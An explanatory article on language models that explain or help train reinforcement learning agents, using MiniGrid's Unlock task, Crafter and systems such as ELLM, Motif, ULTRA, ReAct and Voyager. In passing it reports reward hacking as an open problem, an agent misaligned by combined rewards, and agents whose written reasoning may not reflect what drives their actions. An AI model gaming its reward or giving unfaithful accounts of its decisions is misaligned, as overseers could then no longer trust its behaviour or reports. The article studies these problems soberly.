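# Language models as explainers of reinforcement learning agents

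## What does it mean to explain a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, observes its surroundings and chooses an action. The surroundings then change, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can determine its strategy by reading the network's weights. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to work out what such an agent does and why. Since about 2023, some researchers in the field have used large language models, the text-generating networks behind chatbots, for part of this work. They give a language model evidence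 about a separate, already trained agent and ask it to explain the agent's behavior in plain language.

### An agent that opens a door

MiniGrid is a library of small two-dimensional worlds that researchers use because they can set up new tasks in it quickly (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, *Minigrid & Miniworld*, 2023). Each world is a rectangle of tiles, and each tile holds at most one object, such as a wall, a ball, a key or a door. A key unlocks a door of its own colour (*Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives*, 2019). In the Unlock task, the agent has to fetch a key and open a locked door.

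At each step the agent receives a patch of 7 × 7 tiles. According to the documentation in the Farama Foundation's *Unlock*, three numbers describe each tile: the type of object, its colour, and whether a door is open, closed or locked. The agent replies with one of seven actions, of which the useful ones are turning left or right, moving forward, picking up the key and toggling the door. (The documentation marks picking up as unused, apparently by mistake, since agents trained on Unlock do pick up the key.) The episode ends when the door opens or the steps run out. Failure earns 0, and success earns

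reward = 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps).

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), a study of written summaries of agents, sets a limit of 70 steps. An agent earns about 0.74 for opening the door at step 20 and about 0.23 for opening it at step 60.

A policy π maps each observation o to a probability for every action a, so the agent may choose different actions given the same observation. One run of the agent produces a trajectory (o₀, a₀, r₀, o₁, a₁, r₁, …) of observations, actions and rewards. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, write the return as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

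*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) compared three agents in Unlock. Two were trained with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm, for a million steps in each of three repetitions. One of these had the full view of 7 × 7 tiles and the other saw only 3 × 3. The third agent picked actions at random. They performed as follows over 500 episodes.

| Agent | Mean reward | Mean episode length | Success rate |
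|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed (7 × 7 view) | 0.73 | 20.25 steps | 93% |
| Short-sighted (3 × 3 view) | 0.41 | 44.43 steps | 77% |
| Random | 0.00 | 70 steps | 0% |

Failed runs last the full 70 steps, so the averages mix successes with failures. In successful runs, the goal-directed agent needs only about 16 or 17 steps and the short-sighted one needs about 37. The table ranks the agents well enough, but it doesn't show why the best one still fails one time in fourteen, or how the short-sighted agent finds a door that is usually out of its view.

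Several experiments also use Crafter, a survival game modelled on Minecraft that Hafner introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021). The agent gathers food and materials, fights off monsters and can unlock 22 achievements.

### Why a policy is hard to read

Even in Unlock, the agent's view consists of 147 numbers, which layers of learned weights convert into probabilities for seven actions. None of the weights is labelled "key", so an engineer can inspect every calculation and still not know what the agent is trying to do.

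The reward is little help, because it arrives late. The agent gets nothing for approaching the key or picking it up. Its only reward comes when the door opens, and we can't tell from that reward which earlier moves led to it. *Door Key*, the Farama Foundation's documentation of a longer task in which the agent must also walk to a goal square after opening the door, gives this sparse reward as the reason classical algorithms struggle. Delays are much longer in Crafter, where, as Hafner points out, a sapling may bear fruit many hundreds of steps after the player plants it, so a move that looks idle may contribute to a later reward.

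Behaviour is also hard to explain because it extends over many steps. A policy produces one action at a time, and a single action, such as a left turn, can't be judged good or bad on its own. A pattern such as getting the key before going to the door appears only over a whole run. To find it, someone has to look across many steps and episodes and separate what recurs from what happened once.

### What the older methods leave to the user

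Saliency maps highlight the parts of an observation that most influenced a decision. For one step of the door-opening agent, the map might highlight the tile with the key. The user must then decide whether the agent was moving toward the key or steering around an obstacle. The map also covers only that step.

Selected video clips show users the agent's actual behaviour. A program such as HIGHLIGHTS picks moments when a wrong action would reduce the agent's future reward most. Admoni and colleagues (2025) note that people can take in only so many clips, and that their understanding of the policy depends heavily on which ones they see. Viewers also have to work out for themselves what pattern connects the clips.

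A surrogate model is a simple, readable model, often a decision tree or a set of rules, that imitates the policy. One branch of a tree for Unlock might be "if the key is in view and the agent isn't holding it, turn towards the key." It is hard to know where the surrogate behaves differently from the policy. A small tree may miss much of what the agent does, and a tree large enough to match the agent may be as hard to read as the policy itself.

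Causal explanations trace what an action leads to, for example that the agent picks up the key because the door stays locked without it. Reward-based explanations split the reward an agent expects into parts and show which part favoured which action. There is little to split in Unlock, which has only one reward, but in Crafter such a method could separate the reward for new achievements from the smaller reward for staying healthy. Both approaches typically require access to the agent's internals or expert knowledge of the domain, and the user still has to work out the agent's overall strategy from its separate choices. Some early systems produced sentences by filling in fixed templates. The sentences were easy to read, but the templates failed in cases their designers had not foreseen.

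Admoni and colleagues object that all of this leaves people to reconstruct an agent's intentions from fragments. They were proposing an alternative, but the complaint is fair. However, everything in a video clip happened, even if the choice of clip is misleading. A fluent paragraph about the agent's strategy saves the reader from having to interpret its behavior, but it may describe things that never happened, so it needs stricter standards.

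### Standards for an explanation

A local explanation accounts for one action in one situation, for example that the agent turned left at step 12 because the key was to its left. A global explanation describes the agent's strategy across many situations, such as searching for the key and collecting it before heading for the door. A set of local explanations is not enough to give a global one, because someone must still establish which reasons recur and how often.

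A grounded explanation rests on evidence about the particular agent. Suppose a person reads fifty recorded runs and writes that the agent fetches the key before it opens the door. That sentence is grounded, but the same sentence would be ungrounded if written by someone who had read only the rules of Unlock. The rules force any successful agent to fetch the key first, so the sentence is true of all of them and is of little use as a description of this one. Language models have absorbed a lot of text about games, keys and doors, and can write such sentences without any evidence about the agent.

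An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it sounds right, without being faithful, meaning that it describes how the agent actually decides. Suppose an agent turns left at every wall, and a key happens to be on its left. The explanation "It turned left because the key was on its left" is plausible but not faithful. In the doctoral research summary *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, Admoni (2026) identifies this gap as the danger of using language, because a persuasive explanation can leave people with a false sense of understanding.

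Researchers use "faithful" inconsistently. Admoni and colleagues call a summary faithful if it reflects the behaviours that the policy really produces and contains no invented strategies. Admoni, writing about language models that explain their own answers, defines faithfulness as a match between the features that drive a decision and the features that the explanation emphasises. The second definition is much more demanding, because a summary could describe every recorded move correctly and still be wrong about what prompted the moves. Only the second definition rules out the mistaken explanation of the left turn, which is a good reason to reserve "faithful" for explanations that meet it.

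What a grounded explanation can establish depends on its evidence. Recorded behaviour is the easiest evidence to collect and the weakest. It shows what the agent did and how often, but it cannot separate causes that always occur together. For example, if every recorded episode contains a single key whose colour matches the door's, the recordings cannot show whether the agent pays attention to colour, however many there are.

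A surrogate model goes a step further by turning the record into explicit rules, which also give predictions for situations that nobody recorded. For example, a reader can inspect a decision tree for Unlock to see whether it tests the colour of the key. But this is evidence about the tree, and it applies to the agent only as far as the tree imitates the agent accurately. That accuracy is hardest to verify in unfamiliar situations, where the rules would be most useful.

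Direct queries to the policy give the strongest evidence. The experimenter changes the observation, say by recolouring the key so that it no longer fits the door, feeds the altered view to the real network, and checks whether its action probabilities change. If they do not, colour made no difference in that situation. Recordings leave such causal questions open, but each test covers only one situation, so a global claim would take a great many of them. The ranking is also rough, since a large set of recordings is better evidence than a decision tree that imitates the agent badly.

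Another way to evaluate an explanation is a simulation test, in which a person reads the explanation and then predicts what the agent will do in new situations. The experimenter runs the policy in those situations and counts the correct predictions. The situations have to be new because an explanation that names the agent's action gives away the answer for the situation it explains. A second group should make the predictions without the explanation, since people can predict a lot from just the rules of a game like Unlock.

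A score on the simulation test doesn't always show whether an explanation is true. It is true that the random agent picks actions at random, but readers given that explanation will predict its next move no better than chance. A false explanation can also score well. Someone who wrongly believes that an agent matches keys to doors by colour will predict it correctly as long as every key fits its door, and will fail only when the test includes a key of the wrong colour. A simulation test can therefore expose a false explanation only if its new situations are different enough from the old ones.

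### Who uses the output

Explanation was a minor use of language models in reinforcement learning when Cao and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024. They sorted the work into four roles. As an information processor, a language model converts instructions or observations into a form the agent can learn from, for example by translating varied phrasings of a command into one fixed task language. As a reward designer, it scores the agent's behaviour or writes the code that computes the reward. As a decision-maker, it proposes actions or narrows the options. As a generator, it is either a world model simulator, which produces imagined experience for the agent to learn from, or a policy interpreter, which writes explanations of a policy for people. Cao and colleagues found little literature on policy interpreters, described only three systems, and called for more attention to them.

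Their scheme sorts language models by the kind of work they do, and both halves of the generator category do generate something. For explanation, it is more useful to sort them by who uses the output. A language model is a training aid if its output goes to the learning agent and changes what it learns, and an explainer if its output describes the agent to a human reader.

The sentence "get the key before going to the door" can serve as a goal for an agent in training or as an explanation of a trained agent. As a goal, it does not have to be true of the agent, and it is most useful while the agent still does something else. The test is whether the agent's reward goes up. As an explanation, it has to be true of the agent, and being sensible advice is not enough.

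Some systems serve both the agent and the people who use it. State2Explanation, one of the three that Cao and colleagues describe, learns to link pairs of situations and actions with explanations built from human concepts. Its output helps shape the agent's reward during training and goes to the agent's users afterward. These two uses need separate tests, because faster learning with the help of an explanation is not evidence that the explanation describes the agent correctly.

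## How do language models help train an agent?

A language model can help train an agent without having any evidence of how the trained agent behaves. Two systems from 2023 started the main lines of work. In one, a language model proposes goals, and the agent earns reward for reaching them. In the other, a language model writes the rules of an environment, and a planning program uses those rules to decide what to do. Much of the work since then has tried to prevent the language model's mistakes from affecting the agent.

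### Why random exploration fails

An untrained agent finds its first reward by luck. In Unlock, the reward is for opening the door. If the shortest solution takes 12 moves, an agent choosing at random among seven actions has about a one in 14 billion chance of playing exactly that sequence. Many longer sequences also open the door, so the real odds are much better, but the random agent in Admoni and colleagues' comparison never succeeded. Without a success, every run earns zero, and the training algorithm has no basis for favoring one action over another.

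Enough practice overcomes this in a small world, and the goal-directed agent learned Unlock in a million steps. Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agent far less practice, with 1,000 episodes of at most 50 steps, on a longer task in which it must also reach a goal beyond the door. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) alone succeeded in 59 episodes in a 4 × 4 world and in none in an 8 × 8 world, even with extra rewards for picking up the key and opening the door. When a language model's suggestions also influenced the agent's choices, it succeeded in 997 episodes in the larger world. However, the language model was BERT, a small model that the researchers had first trained to copy an optimal path planner. It was still helping to choose the actions in the episodes they counted, so the result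 is better evidence of how poorly the agent does without guidance than of how much the guided agent learned. They also used a single random seed.

A common way to help an agent explore is to add an intrinsic reward, a bonus that comes from the training set-up rather than from the task. Older methods give this bonus for novelty, such as reaching a situation the agent has not seen before. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) object that most novelty is useless. Television static is always new, and so is every rearrangement of the furniture in a house. People explore more selectively because they already know things like the fact that keys open doors. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) use almost the same example in *Motif*, where an agent that finds its first key does not know that it is related to a locked door.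 Language models have learned this sort of common sense from text, and both groups used it to reward agents.

### Goals from a language model

Du and colleagues call their method ELLM, for Exploring with LLMs. It starts with a captioner, a program that turns raw observations into sentences. In Crafter, the captioner reads the game's internal state and fills in a template with the objects in view, the player's inventory and any needs such as hunger. Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on code, receives this caption with a list of allowed verbs and two worked examples, and is asked what to do. It answers with short goals such as "chop tree" or "place plant". ELLM then drops any goal the agent has already reached in the same episode, so the agent can't collect the same reward repeatedly.

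After the agent acts, a second captioner describes what it did. A small language model, SentenceBERT, converts this caption c and each goal g into lists of numbers, E(c) and E(g), which lie close together when the sentences have similar meanings. ELLM measures the similarity by the cosine of the angle between them:

Δ(c, g) = E(c) · E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖)

The intrinsic reward is the similarity to the best-matching goal, provided it exceeds a threshold T:

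r = maxᵢ Δ(c, gᵢ) if this is greater than T, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that in Unlock the caption mentions a key and a locked door, and the language model proposes the goals "pick up the key" and "open the door". Suppose also that the threshold is 0.9 (all numbers here are made up). When the agent picks up the key, the caption "pick up key" might score 0.97 against the first goal and 0.4 against the second, so the agent earns a reward of 0.97 long before the door opens. When it bumps into a wall, no goal matches and it earns nothing.

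The goals go to the program that computes the reward, and the agent may never receive them. For example, an agent rewarded for meeting the goal "pick up the key" can learn to do so without receiving that sentence as input. Du and colleagues tried giving the agent the goals as an extra input and found no significant advantage during this stage of training.

Du and colleagues tested ELLM in a version of Crafter that made exploration harder. The original game has one "do" action, which attacks when the agent faces a zombie and eats when it faces a plant. They replaced it with combinations of verbs and nouns, many of them nonsense such as "drink furnace", which raised the number of actions from 17 to 260. ELLM's agents learned to unlock about six achievements per episode without any reward from the game. Agents that pursued novelty unlocked fewer than three, and an "oracle" agent, which earned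 reward only for sensible goals from a hand-made list, unlocked nine. Du and colleagues then let the pretrained agents choose half of the exploratory moves while new agents learned seven specific tasks. Results varied a lot between tasks and runs, but only ELLM had some success on all seven.

The other test was Housekeep, in which a simulated robot tidies a room containing five misplaced objects. The language model answered yes or no to whether each object belonged in each place. In every room, it rejected at least 87% of the wrong places, but it accepted 50% to 88% of the right ones. ELLM's agents put more objects away correctly during pretraining than the other agents in three of four rooms. The gains were largest in the two rooms where the language model's answers were most accurate.

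### Later systems depend less on the language model

Motif, which came out the same year, replaces proposed goals with comparisons. Klissarov and colleagues showed Llama 2, a language model from Meta, pairs of messages from NetHack, a difficult dungeon game, and had it say which event was better or decline to choose. They then trained a reward model r to reproduce these preferences, using

P(event 1 is better than event 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

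From then on, the reward model scored new messages without further queries to Llama 2. Agents trained only on this reward reached a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. Agents trained on both rewards also found the oracle, a character deep in the dungeon, in about 30% of episodes. Earlier methods had made no real progress on this task without human demonstrations.

ELLM helped less in a later test. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, reran it with the newer model DeepSeek-V3 in Craftax-Classic, a faster copy of Crafter. After five million steps, ELLM scored 28.4% and plain PPO scored 24.8%, a difference smaller than the spread between PPO's own runs. PPO also processed about 150 times as many steps per second. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ELLM, because Qi and colleagues asked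 for new goals only once every 200 steps to save money. The gain was probably also smaller because PPO could learn from the game's own reward here, while Du and colleagues had pretrained every agent without it.

Qi and colleagues' own method, SGRL, scored 33.8% in the same comparison. In SGRL, the language model writes a program that reads a text description of the game and returns a ranked list of goals. The program then runs without the language model, apart from occasional updates to the ranking. The idea came from systems such as Eureka, which have a language model write the code for a reward function. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) describes Eureka as automating the reward while still relying on reinforcement learning to produce the policy. SGRL also has a language model block actions that don't fit the current goals, but the blocking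 varies in strength and stops for the last fifth of training. When Qi and colleagues kept the blocking at full strength throughout, the agent did well early on but finished at 38.5% after ten million steps, compared with 43.9% with the varying schedule and 40.0% with no blocking.

Nourzad and Joe-Wong (2026), in *MIRA*, make the same retreat explicit in the mathematics. MIRA stores the language model's subgoals in a graph, along with successful stretches of the agent's own play. It then adjusts the advantage A, the estimate of how much better an action is than the agent's average choice in that situation:

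adjusted advantage = ηA + ξU

U measures how closely the agent's behaviour matches the useful entries in the graph. During training, η rises to 1 and ξ falls to 0, so the language model's influence fades until the agent learns from the real reward alone. Nourzad and Joe-Wong tested the method on several tasks, including Door Key, where it succeeded about twice as often as an agent that used ready-made skills from a language model. On a version of Door Key with distracting objects, it needed about 30 queries to a language model per run, while a method that used the model as a constant teacher needed more than 500 to reach a similar final result.

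### Letting the language model write the rules

A world model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, and often the reward. A program can use a good world model to test many possible routes before the agent moves, or to generate imagined runs for the agent to learn from. *SENSEI* (2025) combines world models with intrinsic reward. A model that handles both images and text judges which scenes are interesting, and the agent learns a world model that can predict how interesting an imagined scene would be.

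Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, had a language model write the world model as text. Systems such as SayCan, ReAct and Voyager, by contrast, use the language model to help choose actions. Guan and colleagues argued that language models are better at describing what actions require and cause than at searching through thousands of possible sequences, which good planning programs can already do.

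Their world models use PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which describes each action by its preconditions and effects. An entry for Unlock might look like this:

```
(:action unlock-door
 :parameters (?k - key ?d - door)
 :precondition (and (holding ?k) (facing ?d)
                    (locked ?d) (same-colour ?k ?d))
 :effect (and (not (locked ?d)) (open ?d)))
```

GPT-4 wrote one such entry at a time. For each action, it received a description of the setting, a short description of the action, examples from a different domain and a list of the conditions it had already defined, such as "holding". Guan and colleagues went through all the actions twice, because a condition that GPT-4 introduced for one action could reveal an omission in another. For example, GPT-4 might leave out the fact that a cupboard can be closed until it wrote the entry for opening one.

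A validation program then caught syntax errors in GPT-4's PDDL code, and PDDL experts caught factual errors. For people who don't know PDDL, GPT-4 could translate the code into ordinary English and revise it in response to their objections, also given in English. People do read the language model's text here, but it describes a household or a delivery network rather than explaining an agent.

| Domain | Actions | GPT-4's errors | GPT-4 plans alone | GPT-4 plans with feedback | Planner uses the corrected model |
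|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot | 22 | 53 | 15% | 48% | 95% |
| Logistics | 6 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Tyreworld (changing wheels) | 13 | 4 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The percentages are success rates on 27 household tasks and 21 logistics tasks. Of GPT-4's 59 errors, three were in syntax and 56 were factual. In one factual error, GPT-4 left out the fact that an object can't be picked up while something else is stacked on it. The experts needed 59 messages to fix the 56 factual errors. GPT-3.5 made more than 350 errors in its own world models. When Guan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repair GPT-4's errors, it could not fix them all and sometimes added new ones. With the corrected models, the classical planner Fast Downward failed only when GPT-4 had mistranslated the user's goal.

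The 95% and 100% therefore come from models that experts had corrected, in tasks where the planner started with a perfect description of the scene. The low scores for planning alone are from GPT-4 in May 2023, so they are weak evidence about current systems. The experiment also doesn't train an agent, since the planner relies on a robot that can already carry out each action. Guan and colleagues suggest that the same kind of model could guide a reinforcement learning agent's exploration, even if the model doesn't match the environment perfectly.

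In newer work the language model usually writes the rules as an ordinary program. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for language-based agents, lists the advantages: the program gives the same answer every time, and people can inspect it and test it separately from the language model that wrote it. *Code World Model* (2026) gives examples such as WorldCoder, which revises a Python program as it interacts with the environment, and work by Dainese and colleagues, who generate such programs for reinforcement learning.

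Recorded data can also replace the human experts. In *Mind-Studio* (2026), a language model writes a world model for a game, and the system replays recorded moves through it. If the predictions differ from the recording, the system returns up to 20 mismatches to the language model for repair, and repeats this at most three times. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), a standard search method used a world model that had correctly predicted every tested move of Connect Four, and beat the same language model playing directly by 29 games to 1. The paper's experiments on simple games cost about two dollars in total. But a world model that predicts every tested move correctly may still be wrong about others, and search may reach positions that the test didn't include.

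### Checking predictions against a simulator

A language model can also predict the effects of single actions, and these predictions can be used in the reward. This is risky because the agent will learn to do whatever the reward favours, even when the reward is based on the language model's mistakes. *Reward-Zero* (2026) lists open problems with rewards derived from language, including text that doesn't fit what the agent observes, hidden biases in the language model, and reward hacking, in which the agent scores well without doing the task.

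*GAPL* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrects a language model's predictions before they reach the agents, which drive simulated cars. For each candidate action, such as accelerating or turning left, the language model estimates four quantities over the next several steps: task reward, crash risk, energy use and comfort. A separate neural network, the grounder, learns to estimate the same quantities from a simulator, which repeats each action for several steps and records the outcome.

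A formula ψ combines the grounder's four estimates into one score, which rises with task reward and falls with crash risk and energy use. (It also rises with the comfort term. As the paper defines that term, a jerky ride makes it larger, so one of the signs is presumably a slip.) A third component, the distiller D, learns to convert the language model's estimates into the score that the grounder would have given, by minimising

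(D(language model's estimates) − ψ(grounder's estimates))².

The agent's reward is a weighted sum of the simulator's own reward, the language model's score after the distiller corrects it, and the grounder's score. If the language model consistently underestimates the crash risk of changing lanes, the distiller can learn to compensate before the error encourages the agent to change lanes.

The agents crashed less often than those of the best competing method in all four driving scenarios. On the highway, collisions fell from 3.11% to 2.18% of episodes, and at intersections from 5.79% to 5.18%. Cui and colleagues also report a higher reward, but their reward includes the terms that GAPL adds, so collisions are the fairer measure. Removing the simulator's estimates hurt performance most, raising the average distance from the intended path by 3.05. Removing the language model raised it by 1.74,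 so its predictions contributed something the simulator's estimates did not.

Cui and colleagues use "grounding" to mean agreement with the dynamics of the road, but a grounded explanation of an agent needs evidence about the agent. The grounder learns from randomly chosen actions before the driving policy begins to train, and then stays fixed. Its estimates may therefore predict very well what happens when a car keeps accelerating, but they contain no information about when the finished policy accelerates.

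### Why wrong text can still train a good agent

The same point applies to the other systems. Adapted to the door-opening agent, their text would look roughly like this:

| Method | Text for Unlock | What uses the text | What the text describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLM | "Pick up the key." | The program that computes the reward | Something worth doing |
| Motif | "Finding a key is better than hitting a wall." | The reward model, during its training | The value of events |
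| Guan and colleagues' method | "A matching key opens a locked door." | A planner, after people have corrected the rules | The environment |
| GAPL | "Moving forward brings the agent closer to the key and carries no risk." | The distiller, and through it the reward | The likely effects of an action |

Every sentence in the table would stay the same even if training failed and the agent ended up turning in circles. The rule about keys and doors holds for the goal-directed, short-sighted and random agents.

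Researchers judge this text by the return of the agent that trains with it, and the return can be high even when much of the text is bad. About 35% of the goals that ELLM's language model suggested in Crafter were impossible, senseless or wrong for the situation. Among the goals for which agents earned reward, 32.4% defied common sense, yet the agents learned twice as many achievements as agents rewarded for seeking novelty. When Du and colleagues put fewer example goals in the prompt, the share of good suggestions fell from 64.9% to 34.1%, but the agents performed about as well during pretraining.

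Even false reports of the agent's own behaviour did limited harm to training. Du and colleagues replaced the exact captioner for the agent's actions with one trained on 1,747 human and synthetic captions. With the new captioner, the system rewarded the agent for achievements it had not unlocked, often because two captions shared a word such as "wood". The captioner also missed every case of chopping grass, because people had described the result, a sapling, instead of the action. Performance dropped but remained fairly good, although the captions would have been unacceptable as an account of what the agent did.

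An agent can learn despite errors in a language model's advice because it keeps acting in the real environment. It gets no reward for a suggested goal that it can't reach. Pursuing a reachable but pointless goal takes some time, though it may still lead the agent to useful parts of the environment. Methods such as MIRA also phase the advice out, so that the agent can unlearn bad habits. The better this works, the less the early advice has to resemble the final policy.

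Some errors do hurt the agent. Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, and Du and colleagues warn that such an omission can permanently keep an agent from learning a key skill. When Nourzad and Joe-Wong used Gemma 3, a language model from Google, it recommended checking the door after every pickup, and the agent wasted steps. A low return can reveal such harmful advice, but not whether the agent followed it.

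The training text is reasonable evidence for guessing what an agent does. An agent rewarded for picking up keys probably picks up keys, but this is worth checking because rewards can combine in unexpected ways. Klissarov and colleagues found that adding a sensible reward from a language model to the task's own reward could produce an agent misaligned with the task. They call this effect "misalignment by composition", and someone who had read only the two rewards would have described that agent wrongly.

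### When a diagnosis goes back into training

Training aids are harder to distinguish from explainers when the language model does study an agent. Tan, Yan and Yang (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, start with an agent that has stopped improving. They record its runs, convert them into text and give them to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, along with a description of the task. GPT-4o identifies the critical states, where the agent's action strongly affects its future reward. For each one, it explains what went wrong or right and, if needed, suggests a better action.

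One example comes from Pong, a simple version of table tennis. GPT-4o wrote that at step 150 the racket was too far to the left to reach the ball, and attributed this to a series of poor moves that began around step 60. This is a local explanation of a particular agent, based on its recorded behaviour.

The system, called ULTRA, then uses the analysis to retrain the agent. It stores the better actions in a table, and whenever the agent enters a critical state, the stored action replaces its own choice. GPT-4o also scores the action taken there, and the agent receives

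reward = environment's reward + α × GPT-4o's score,

where α was 0.5 in Pong and 0.1 in the other tasks. In all other states the agent acts for itself and receives the ordinary reward.

| Task | Agent before | With better actions | With scores | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 3,572 | 3,842 | 3,891 | 3,987 |
| Walker2d (two-legged robot) | 3,640 | 3,804 | 3,957 | 4,206 |
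| Ant (four-legged robot) | 5,865 | 6,024 | 6,102 | 6,250 |

These average returns show that the procedure works as a training aid. Tan and colleagues also tested how well GPT-4o chose the critical states by replacing its choices with those of StateMask, a neural network built for that purpose, while keeping GPT-4o's scores. The return in Pong fell from 0.5 to 0.4. This suggests that GPT-4o had found better places to intervene, although a gap of 0.1 is no larger than the spread of the results. The result doesn't show that GPT-4o was right about why the agent had failed in those states.

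A wrong diagnosis could have produced the same improvement. Suppose the short-sighted agent in Unlock picks up the key and then walks in circles, because it turns left whenever it sees only empty floor. A language model wrongly concludes that the agent has forgotten where the door is, and recommends following the wall. Rewarding the agent for following the wall stops the circling, and it opens more doors. The higher return would count as evidence for both the advice and the diagnosis, even though the diagnosis was false.

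Successful retraining makes even a correct diagnosis out of date. If the agent no longer walks in circles, the diagnosis that it does is true only of the earlier version. To check whether it was ever true, an experimenter would have to keep a copy of the old agent and test it before retraining. The copy could start with the key in hand, facing empty floor, in rooms it had not seen. If it turned left even when the door was in view a few steps to its right, forgetting would be a poor explanation for the turn.

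## Does an agent that narrates its own actions explain them?

ULTRA used GPT-4o to diagnose an agent that could not describe itself. Many newer agents run on language models and describe their actions in ordinary English as they act. How much this text explains their behaviour depends on when the model writes it and what evidence it has at that moment.

Suppose a language model playing Unlock writes "The door is yellow, so I need the yellow key" and then picks up the yellow key. It wrote this reasoning after reading the rules and every observation so far and before acting, so the text may be one of the causes of the action but cannot be a report of it.

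A person could instead ask the model afterwards why it picked up the key. The model can base this self-explanation on the record of the game, including its own move. It may also have some access to the computation that produced the move. Without that access, its explanation is a guess based on a record that anyone else could read.

Commentary comes from a separate program that watches the game. This program has the observations, the actions and whatever it has learned about how people discuss such games, but no access to the policy. The sentence about the yellow key could come word for word from any of these sources, so a reader could not judge from the wording how well it explains the agent's behavior.

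### Text that helps choose the action

ReAct, short for "reason and act", is a way of prompting a language model to alternate between thinking in words and acting. An ordinary agent chooses from a set of actions A. *ReAct* (2022) enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, so writing a sentence also counts as an action.

*Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) sets out the cycle. At step t the model has a context cₜ, which holds all its earlier actions and observations, and it picks the next action with probability π(aₜ | cₜ). If it writes a thought âₜ, nothing changes in the environment. The thought simply joins the context:

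cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

The model then chooses its next action from the longer context. When the task is to answer a question, the actions are searching for an entry, looking up a phrase and finishing with an answer. A made-up trace for Unlock, with simplified actions, might begin like this:

| Step | Text | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | "The door is locked and yellow, so I need the yellow key." | The context only |
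| Action | Pick up the yellow key | The environment |
| Observation | "You are carrying the yellow key." | The context |
| Thought | "Now I can go to the door." | The context only |

The model reads the first thought before it picks up the key, so the thought can affect the action, which a commentator's sentence cannot do. Reasoning text is therefore a better candidate for an explanation than most text about agents. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* credits ReAct's visible reasoning with making it clear how the model reaches an answer.

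But a thought that can affect an action may still have no effect on it. Suppose the room contains two yellow keys, either of which opens the door, and the model writes "I'll take the key on the left." An experimenter could change only "left" to "right" and let the model continue. If it still takes the left key, something other than the written thought determined its choice.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports experiments with ReAct in AlfWorld, a text game about household chores. ReAct succeeded there because the worked examples in the prompt closely resembled the task, not because it mixed reasoning with actions or because of what the reasoning text contained. Small changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, could hurt the agent's performance.

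If an agent does equally well with different thoughts, the thoughts explain little of its success. They might still explain individual moves, but a success rate can't show whether they do. The experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Developers have since trained models heavily to reason in text before they answer, so newer agents may depend more on what they write. The test is worth repeating on each new agent, because neither the earlier result nor reading the text can show whether that agent depends on what it writes.

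*Voyager* (2023) describes an agent whose text has a more direct effect. Voyager plays Minecraft, and its actions are programs. GPT-4 writes a short program for a task, and the program moves the player. *VoyagerVision* (2025) divides the work among three prompted roles. One proposes the next task after reading a description of the surrounding blocks and the player's inventory. Another turns the task into JavaScript, using a code library called Mineflayer that controls a Minecraft player. A critic then checks whether the task succeeded. An attempt to make a sword might go like this:

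1. The proposed task is "craft an iron sword".
2. The program tries to craft the sword at once and fails.
3. The critic finds too little iron in the inventory and recommends collecting more.
4. GPT-4 writes a new program, shown here in simplified form:

```
async function craftIronSword(bot) {
  // Get enough iron before crafting
  await mineIron(bot, 2);
  await smeltIron(bot, 2);
  await craftItem(bot, "iron_sword");
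}
```

5. The critic confirms that the player has a sword, and Voyager stores the program in a skill library, where later programs can call it.

This code is very good evidence of how the player will behave. The player will mine iron before it crafts the sword because the code controls the player and those lines come in that order. The comment in the second line could be wrong, since it has no effect on what the player does. A reader who knows JavaScript can also predict what the program will attempt in a Minecraft world that nobody has recorded.

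Voyager's skills are easy to read, but you can't tell from a skill's program why GPT-4 proposed a sword instead of a shelter. A neural network chose that goal, and the choice is no easier to interpret than those of other language models. Any reason GPT-4 writes for it has the same standing as a thought in ReAct.

### Are these systems narrators?

When introducing their own method for summarising agents, Admoni and colleagues describe ReAct and Voyager as studies that prompt language models to narrate behaviour in real time, and SayCan, a 2022 system for robots, as building a symbolic simulator. They object that such efforts are often not grounded in the actual dynamics and give local explanations where a global one is needed. Parts of this description are wrong.

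Narration can be removed without changing the events. Without its code, Voyager's player would stand still. Removing ReAct's thoughts would change the context from which the model chooses every later action, even if the agent performed just as well without them. In both systems, the text is part of the control loop and is mainly for the agent's use.

The text is also regularly tested against the environment. ReAct gets an observation after each action. Voyager gets feedback from the game, including error messages when a program fails, and revises the program until the critic accepts it or the attempt ends. This feedback will soon correct a false belief about how much iron the player has.

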